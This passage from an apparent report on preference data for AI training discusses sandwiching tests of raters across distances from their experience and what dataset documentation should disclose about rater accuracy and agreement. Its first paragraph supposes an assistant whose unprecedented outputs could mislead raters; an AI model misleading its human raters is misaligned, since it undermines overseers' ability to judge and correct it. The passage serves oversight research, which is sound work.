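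Sandwiching can't directly test ratings of outputs that no expert can judge, but a company could run it on cases at several distances from the raters' experience. If the assistant closes 60% of the gap on nearby cases but only 20% on more distant ones, the company has good reason not to trust it on unprecedented outputs. A steady 60% would be encouraging, but an unprecedented output could still mislead in a way that none of the tested cases did.

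### What a dataset's documentation should report

Anyone who buys or reuses preference data needs to know which cases the raters had learned from and how the supplier assigned the work. The documentation should also give the number of test items in each distance group, the raters' accuracy on them, and how often raters declined. Without the accuracy for each group, a buyer can't tell whether raters who were 82% accurate overall were equally accurate in every group or only 55% accurate on the cases that matter most to the buyer.

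Other useful figures are raw agreement and kappa, consistency on repeated items, and the share of ratings that harder-to-find experts reversed. The dataset should include each rater's choices under an anonymous code, along with any AI help the rater saw. Buyers can then recalculate the weights if they later learn that some raters were unreliable.

Developers and suppliers were uneven in what they published in 2025 and 2026. As noted earlier, the leading companies keep their balance of human and AI feedback private, and many developers discard the record of who gave each label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes a third gap. It used two datasets that allow consistency checks, but more widely used datasets lack the repeated items needed for them.

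Some smaller companies disclosed more. Chang and colleagues, at the software company Uniphore, published how often people agreed with the team's constructed answers before and after filtering. Forum AI reported how much its experts agreed and its AI judge's weak results on whole answers. Dooskin's company published its failed experiments and the experts' individual responses. But these reports describe evaluation tools, not the preference data behind the leading chatbots. *LLJ Cards* (2026) offers best practices for AI judges.

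If a supplier has no test items for its most unfamiliar group, it should leave that group's accuracy blank in the documentation and state how many of the ratings fall in that group, so that buyers don't assume the overall accuracy applies to it.
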